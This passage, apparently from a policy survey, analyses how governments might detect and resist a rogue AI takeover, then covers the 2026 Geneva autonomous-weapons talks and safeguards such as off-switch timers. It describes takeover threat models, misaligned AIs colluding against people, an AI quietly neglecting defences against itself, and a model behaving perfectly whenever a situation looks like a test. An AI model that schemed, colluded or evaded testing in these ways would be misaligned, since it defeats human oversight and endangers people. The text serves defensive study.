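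The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. Nobody can know in advance how much equipment would fail. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to keep fighting, so the attack would help the AI if it recovered first. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

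Shutting down the internet could keep the AI from spreading further and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But there is no single place to shut it down from, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and many of the companies that run it are outside the United States. A shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise the rest of the fight without the internet.

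Vermeer thinks that releasing other software against the AI is more likely to work, though highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power that the AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever computers it could find. However, people might be unable to control a program with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI, and a tightly controlled one might lose.

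He concluded that existing tools would probably fail, that governments should plan joint responses before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential. These conclusions apply to an AI that is already everywhere and needs no maintenance, and no such AI exists. Before an AI reaches that stage, people could use the local measures he left out. He says that if people know where the AI is, cutting power to a cluster of data centres might be better than a nuclear pulse.

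*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes another, more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that engineers can design practical safeguards for American infrastructure even against a future superintelligence. Such safeguards would also work against human attackers, such as a hostile state or a company trying to seize power.

### Would people know in time?

A government can't cut power to the right data centre until it knows that an AI is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which people played the American president's senior security advisers. The players first heard that an attack through vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had done it, had spread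 through systems worldwide and were taking control of factories.

The players wanted opposite responses depending on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and try to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. A wrong guess could start a war between the two countries best placed to stop the AI. OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack showed that this kind of confusion is realistic.

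Some steps made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But the players judged that the government had little ability to shut down robots and infrastructure selectively. Private companies own most of these systems, many of the robots come from abroad, and no one had a list of which systems to shut down first. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines. They also wanted backup systems for food, finance and health care, communications that the AI could not have compromised, and a private channel to Beijing.

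They disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought it might be necessary, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise is better evidence of what a government would lack in a crisis than of how the crisis would end, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials and the exercise assumed that the AI had already spread widely.

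In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough. He compares the AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and then rise up together when they see a real chance. Scattered incidents might happen beforehand, but they would not make the world stop using AI. A robot build-up would be easy to see, but people would also have to recognise it as a threat.

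In a hypothetical emergency described by Wasil and colleagues in 2024, the first warning comes from a few employees at an AI company. They are alarmed by a new system but don't know whom in the government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends regular interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by experts, auditors inside the companies, and drills. It also suggests deciding in advance which events should trigger an emergency plan. These measures are cheap compared with anything in Vermeer's study, and they would work at a stage when switching off a few buildings might be enough to stop the AI.

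### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin thinks *AI 2027* makes people too helpless. In the scenario, the leading AI's power to attack grows enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 people still have no better protection against disease.

Buterin's most detailed example of a defence that the scenario neglects is protection against an airborne disease. His rough guess is that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission fourfold, tests that immediately told people they were infected could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. That would be enough to stop even measles from spreading, since someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Constant monitoring for unknown viruses would also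 make it harder for a disease to infect most of the world unnoticed. Buterin admits that people may not be able to deploy all this quickly.

Buterin makes similar arguments about computers and persuasion. Attackers have an advantage if only they have an AI that finds flaws in software, but programmers who have one too can fix the flaws before release. People could also have a slightly weaker AI, loyal to them, check what a very persuasive AI tells them. Buterin concedes that his measures against disease would not stop the insect-sized drones in *AI 2027*. But he thinks that drones could not win as suddenly and cleanly as the scenario's disease does, and that it is easier to see how people could defend against them.

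Even an imperfect defence might deter an AI that already held a powerful position, if the AI's attack had a high chance of partly failing. This applies while the AI still has something to lose. Deterrence would be weaker against an AI that could fail and try again.

Buterin says this can work only if the AI doesn't already control local security forces everywhere, can't disable every country's defences at once, and hasn't convinced people that they don't need defences. He therefore prefers locally run defences to a single worldwide surveillance system, which a powerful AI could take over and turn against people. For the same reason, he wants many groups to have access to advanced AI, so that no one gets far ahead.

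### The *AI 2027* reply

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted part of this. He expects a real takeover to be messier than the scenario's, perhaps more like a war than a single strike. He also agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack. His main objection is that such a rival would probably not exist. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors, which would leave people getting their air filters and security software from the same AI they needed protection from.

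That AI could loudly support many useful defence projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and people might not find this suspicious. Tom Davidson, who joined the discussion, suggested asking the AI and human experts separately for the 50 most promising defences, then investigating if the AI missed good ones. He doubted that a company would go to this much trouble.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a head start matters. Kokotajlo feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thought six months might not matter, because factories and equipment take years to build. Robots also take time to build, which supports Davidson's view unless the leading AI can use its advantage without many robots.

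Even strong defences might not win a war. As Kokotajlo put it, France could have a power grid that no superintelligence can hack, but it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. Buterin's measures would make it harder to kill everyone at once, but would do less to stop an AI that already had the strongest army and was willing to fight for years.

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, raised a more general doubt in the same discussion. He noted that some chatbots had drawn people into delusions, but nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk them out of it. Defences that are technically possible often arrive late or never. Buterin doesn't claim that they come automatically, and in much of his essay he urges people to start building them.

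### Would other AIs help people?

If many companies and countries had advanced AI, this could prevent any single system from defeating all the others, but Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that this balance of power would fail if the AIs shared goals opposed to people's and cooperated. An army that relied on AI for its defence might find that its own systems had joined the attackers. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of all the AIs relative to that of people, regardless of how many companies had AI.

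Lukas Finnveden, who worked with Davidson on the coup research, thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together and divide the gains. Governments could make this harder by buying military AI from several companies, but he doubted they could prevent it once the systems were far more capable than people. Another commenter pointed out that even hundreds of companies might produce similar AIs, because they would use similar methods and data.

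Davidson asked why the AIs would side with each other rather than make a deal with people. A single defector could expose the whole plot. People could reward it through courts and contracts that they already have reason to respect, whereas AIs planning to break every law would have trouble trusting one another's promises. He noted that revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. Finnveden agreed that people should try to make such offers, but he thought it less than 50% likely that they would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. People might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth.

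Karnofsky's argument works only if the AIs cooperate. Davidson gives a reason to doubt that they would, at least while people can still check an informer's story and have something to offer in return. Relying on an AI defender that people can't check is risky, because they wouldn't learn whose side it was on until the attack.

### Could people survive in remote places?

If everything else failed, some people might survive by being hard to reach. Isolation worked against disease in the 1918 influenza pandemic, when American Samoa kept ships out and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. Polar stations and submarines are even more isolated, but they depend on outside supplies. A refuge that had to last for decades would need its own food, energy, tools and doctors.

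Unlike a disease, an AI might search for people, as in *AI 2027*. A commenter on Buterin's essay argued that an AI could ignore anyone who stayed hidden underground, because they could not build a rival industry without revealing themselves. On this view, a refuge might save lives for a long time without giving people any way to regain control.

Refuges would help most if the AI destroyed the power stations and factories it depended on, because the survivors could then come out and rebuild. If its industry kept growing instead, the refuges might eventually become unlivable even if the AI never looked for them.

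### Which defences would automation weaken?

Many of these defences work because people still do essential jobs. The table shows how that could change as machines take over more work in armies and industry.

| Defence | What it relies on | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off data centres | People who run the sites and the grid | Weaker if machines run and guard both, and costlier as more of life depends on AI |
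| Withholding repairs and chips | Work that machines can't yet do | Gone once AI is self-sufficient |
| Refusing orders | Soldiers and police who can disobey | Gone if machines replace them |
| Other AI systems | Rivals that are trustworthy and independent | Stronger if they exist, a danger if they side with the attacker |
| Clean air and immunity | Equipment in ordinary buildings and protection in people's bodies | Little change while people make and control the equipment |
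| Remote refuges | The high cost of searching everywhere | Weaker as machines make searching cheaper |

Ajeya Cotra expects that, well after AI becomes self-sufficient, every country will rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could take over very easily if they wanted to. Such an easy takeover is plausible if the systems act together, since people would have no forces of their own. Counter-drone weapons would not help if the same AI controlled them.

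Governments could deliberately keep some of this leverage by requiring power stations to have manual switches, training crews to run the grid without AI, and keeping enough human soldiers to guard both. These measures would cost the most where automation saved the most money.

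## Would rules on autonomous weapons lower the risk?

Rules on autonomous weapons could make an AI takeover somewhat harder, mainly by keeping armed forces staffed with people who might refuse an order. But no treaty on these weapons exists yet, and the rules governments are discussing concern how states fight wars. They would do little about an AI that advises commanders, and nothing about one that doesn't need weapons to take over.

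### What the Geneva conference decided

The 128 countries in the CCW hold a review conference every five years. Before the seventh, in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group of government experts will do this work, then recommend in 2028 whether the result should be binding, Anews reports.

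The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) pointed out before the conference that this gives each great power a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the veto worked in practice. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. A clear majority backed negotiations early in the week. By Thursday the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning, countries were still discussing a text that would have committed them to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither.

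Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. But according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Washington did not want a binding treaty either, though. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that in October the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument.

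Russia says the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Its delegate told a United Nations preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for extra limits, and that each state should decide for itself how people control such weapons. India wanted more discussion first and warned against stigmatizing the technology.

Most governments disagree with Russia. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to 5 for negotiations, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A year earlier, 156 states supported a weaker text that asked only for work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition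 of campaign groups.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty in the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, or outside the UN, as countries did with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not cover the armies most likely to give an AI a large arsenal.

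### What the experts agreed on in September

The experts' consensus report contains elements for a future instrument but creates no new legal duties. It affirms that the laws of war apply, requires "control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons, and includes measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The report is vague about how much control people must have. Italy's delegate said the control could be direct or indirect. Turkey said for the record that the report should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. An officer who chooses an area and a type of target in the morning might therefore count as controlling the weapon's attacks that afternoon.

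According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed one paragraph to reach agreement, because some states rejected the word "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria's delegate regretted the loss and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. France later listed other subjects that the report leaves out, including technical standards for testing and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Both omissions matter for takeover, partly because a weapon that could rewrite its own mission would be especially hard to control.

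### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit the rest. The first kind is weapons whose effects people can't adequately foresee or control, and the second is weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The second ban would outlaw a drone that searches a village for people, but the Harpy, which hunts radars, could remain legal.

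The ICRC has long recommended limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of attacks with the autonomous weapons that would remain legal. It also recommends keeping these weapons away from civilians and requiring that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

The ICRC now links these rules to the wider problem of controlling AI. In ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), it says that AI systems are showing their potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, so states have no time to lose. This warning fairly reflects the year's incidents with AI agents, though none involved a weapon.

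### American and Chinese policy

The American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, was updated in January 2023. It allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised guns that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for an urgent military need.

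The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is closer to a takeover safeguard than anything the CCW has adopted. However, the directive is only internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without outside approval.

China's position is less clear. It abstained in October and says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri told Excélsior that this ambiguity was calculated. Yet the Guardian counted China among the states that in November supported a new protocol or were open to one.

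In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, China listed the features of an autonomous weapon it would consider unacceptable. Two of them resemble those of a rogue AI, since nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, and it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expected. But many analysts think a weapon would be unacceptable under this definition only if it had every feature on the list, including indiscriminate killing. On that reading, a ban would cover almost nothing, because armies have little reason to build weapons they can't stop.

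### How the rules might help against a takeover

All these rules assume a human commander who knows the law and has some reason to obey it. An AI seizing power would ignore them, but they could still help by changing the armed forces in place at the time.

A ban on weapons that hunt people would leave fewer of them for an AI to take over. It would also discourage armies from collecting the images and writing the software that such weapons need. But it would not cover drones that people fly, which make up almost all of Ukraine's target of seven million drones a year. An AI could try to take the pilot's place or install different software on these drones.

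Rules might do more by keeping people in the armed forces who can refuse orders, though how much more depends on the wording. If a person had to approve each strike, an army launching drone strikes at Ukraine's October rate would need about 8,300 approvals a day, probably from thousands of different people. If one approval could launch a swarm of 200 drones, it would need only about 40 a day. Both armies could claim to have a human in the loop, but an AI would have to deceive or replace far fewer people in the one that used swarms.

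Human approval could also slow a crisis. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* warns that military decisions may move beyond the limits of human thought, and that accidents and miscalculations will probably lead to escalation if states share no guardrails. Escalation matters for takeover because frightened governments might give AI more authority, as they do in *AI 2027*. The delay would help only if both sides accepted it, since an army that waited for approval might lose to one that didn't.

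Some campaigners also see autonomous weapons as practice for governing much more capable AI. They argue that if states can't agree on rules for drones, they are unlikely to agree on rules for superintelligence. On this view, the events in Geneva are discouraging. But states might find it easier to agree on preventing an AI takeover, once their leaders believed the danger was real, because drones are useful to armies now, whereas no government benefits from an AI that takes power from it.

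### Do weapons rules distract from controlling AI?

People who worry mainly about advanced AI can object that the debate focuses on the wrong technology. In most published scenarios the danger comes from a very capable system in a data centre, not from an autonomous weapon. A treaty on drones would not affect how companies train such a system, test it or decide to release it, and diplomats could use the time they spend on the treaty to discuss those questions.

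The objection about time is weak. The CCW's experts held only 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, and most of the participants were specialists in weapons and the laws of war. They probably wouldn't otherwise have worked on how companies train AI. The two subjects also share many campaigners. Max Tegmark, for example, criticised the result in Geneva and runs the Future of Life Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for years.

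Rules could also give false reassurance, which is a more serious problem. A country could join the strictest treaty and have people approve every strike, while a single AI model chose all the targets those people saw. The country's government might believe it had dealt with the danger. SIPRI (2025) gave a related warning that states might be missing an opportunity to connect their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI in general.

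The talks on military AI are not going well either. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest international summit on the subject signed its agreement, according to CIGI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States stayed away from a United Nations meeting in June. Weapons rules do not seem to be replacing broader rules that governments would otherwise adopt.

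Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that "ban or bust" framing obscures where states already agree. Treating weapons rules and AI rules as alternatives could likewise obscure where they overlap. For example, a duty to keep officers able to check what an AI tells them would belong in both.

### Would restraint help rivals?

The military objection is that rules restrain only the countries that obey them. Russia already uses drones that reportedly choose their own targets, and jamming gives every army a reason to want them. An army that gave them up might lose more soldiers, or lose the war. Countries also abandon rules when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia.

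Supporters of a treaty can answer that its limits would apply to both sides. Ukraine has more reason than any other country to want autonomous drones, yet LB.ua lists it among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. But a treaty might not restrain Russia, and Ukraine would be taking a large risk by giving up autonomous drones when Russia could secretly keep its own.

The objection is much weaker against rules meant to prevent AI takeover, because an army that lets an untrustworthy AI command its weapons endangers itself first, whatever its rivals do. That may be why the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A general who would reject a ban on terminal guidance might still accept a rule that no AI may command an entire air force.

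The pressure of speed that Scharre describes limits this self-interest. If an enemy's AI commanded its forces much faster than people could, a government might risk losing control later to avoid defeat now. Self-interest would also restrain a government only if it recognised the risk, and an AI that was hiding its aims would look reliable.

### Rules aimed at takeover itself

Rules to prevent an AI takeover would classify systems differently from the CCW, because the risk of takeover depends on how much a system can understand and plan, not on whether it can fire by itself. The software in a Phalanx gun can kill without human approval, but it can't plan a coup. A general-purpose AI agent might be able to plan one, even if a person had to approve each of its attacks.

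One rule would therefore keep such agents out of weapons command. They could still translate documents or plan deliveries, but could not send orders to weapons or to the software that controls them. Some AI companies already set such limits, though only in contracts. The influence a model gains by giving advice is harder to limit. An army could reduce it by having separate staff prepare some plans without the model and by letting officers see the original intelligence. Both would take time, and officers might start to skip them in a fast war.

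Another safeguard would be a way to disable weapons without going through the AI or the network it uses. The officials in RAND's exercise wanted physical off switches for similar reasons. The enemy would try to trigger a radio switch and could succeed, and the signal would not reach a drone with no antenna. A timer that permanently disables the weapon unless soldiers reset it by hand would avoid both problems.

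The CCW already has a rule like this for mines. Under its 1996 mine protocol, anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If a million robots had equally reliable timers and nobody renewed them, only about a thousand would still work after four months. Small attack drones hardly need a timer, since their batteries run down in minutes. Timers would matter more for ground robots and for drones that can recharge themselves. Four months is far too long to stop a coup, so the timers would have to expire within days, and soldiers would have to visit each machine every few days to renew them.

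Governments could also limit how many weapons a single control system can command. Countries would accept this more easily than a worldwide cap on drones, because it need not reduce the total. A cap is unrealistic while Russia and Ukraine each want millions of drones a year, and a country under invasion would be foolish to accept one. If an army divided a million drones into a thousand fleets with separate controls, an intruder would have to get into a thousand systems instead of one. This would help only if the fleets ran software from different suppliers, which would cost more and make it harder for them to fight together.

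### Can anyone check the software?

Arms control has worked best with large objects that inspectors can count. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads, and inspectors visited bases to check. But an army could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval before attacking, then remove that requirement with a software update the same day.

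Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a number computed from the entire program that changes if anyone alters even one character, and check on a later visit that it was the same. This would show that the software on the inspected drones had not changed, but an army could still load different software when a war began. Governments are also unlikely to let rivals study the program itself. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the experts' report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

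Investigators can sometimes learn more from the wreckage after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could help them by requiring every weapon to keep a protected record of who approved each attack. That would help a court and might deter some commanders, but evidence collected afterwards is of little use once a takeover has succeeded.

A government that checks its own weapons has full access to the software, but it faces the harder technical question of whether an AI has hidden aims. Programmers can't find out by reading a large model, because it consists of billions of numbers. Tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaved in one situation in a million, a million random tests would have a 37% chance of never finding it ((1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37). A model waiting for a real chance to take power would be even harder to catch, because it might behave perfectly in every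 situation that looked like a test.

It would be easier to check the equipment that lets a fleet work without people, such as automatic stations that charge, load and launch drones. Large numbers of these stations would be hard to hide, and a software update could not create them. As long as soldiers have to charge, load and launch the drones, an AI needs their help to use the fleet, whatever program the drones are running.
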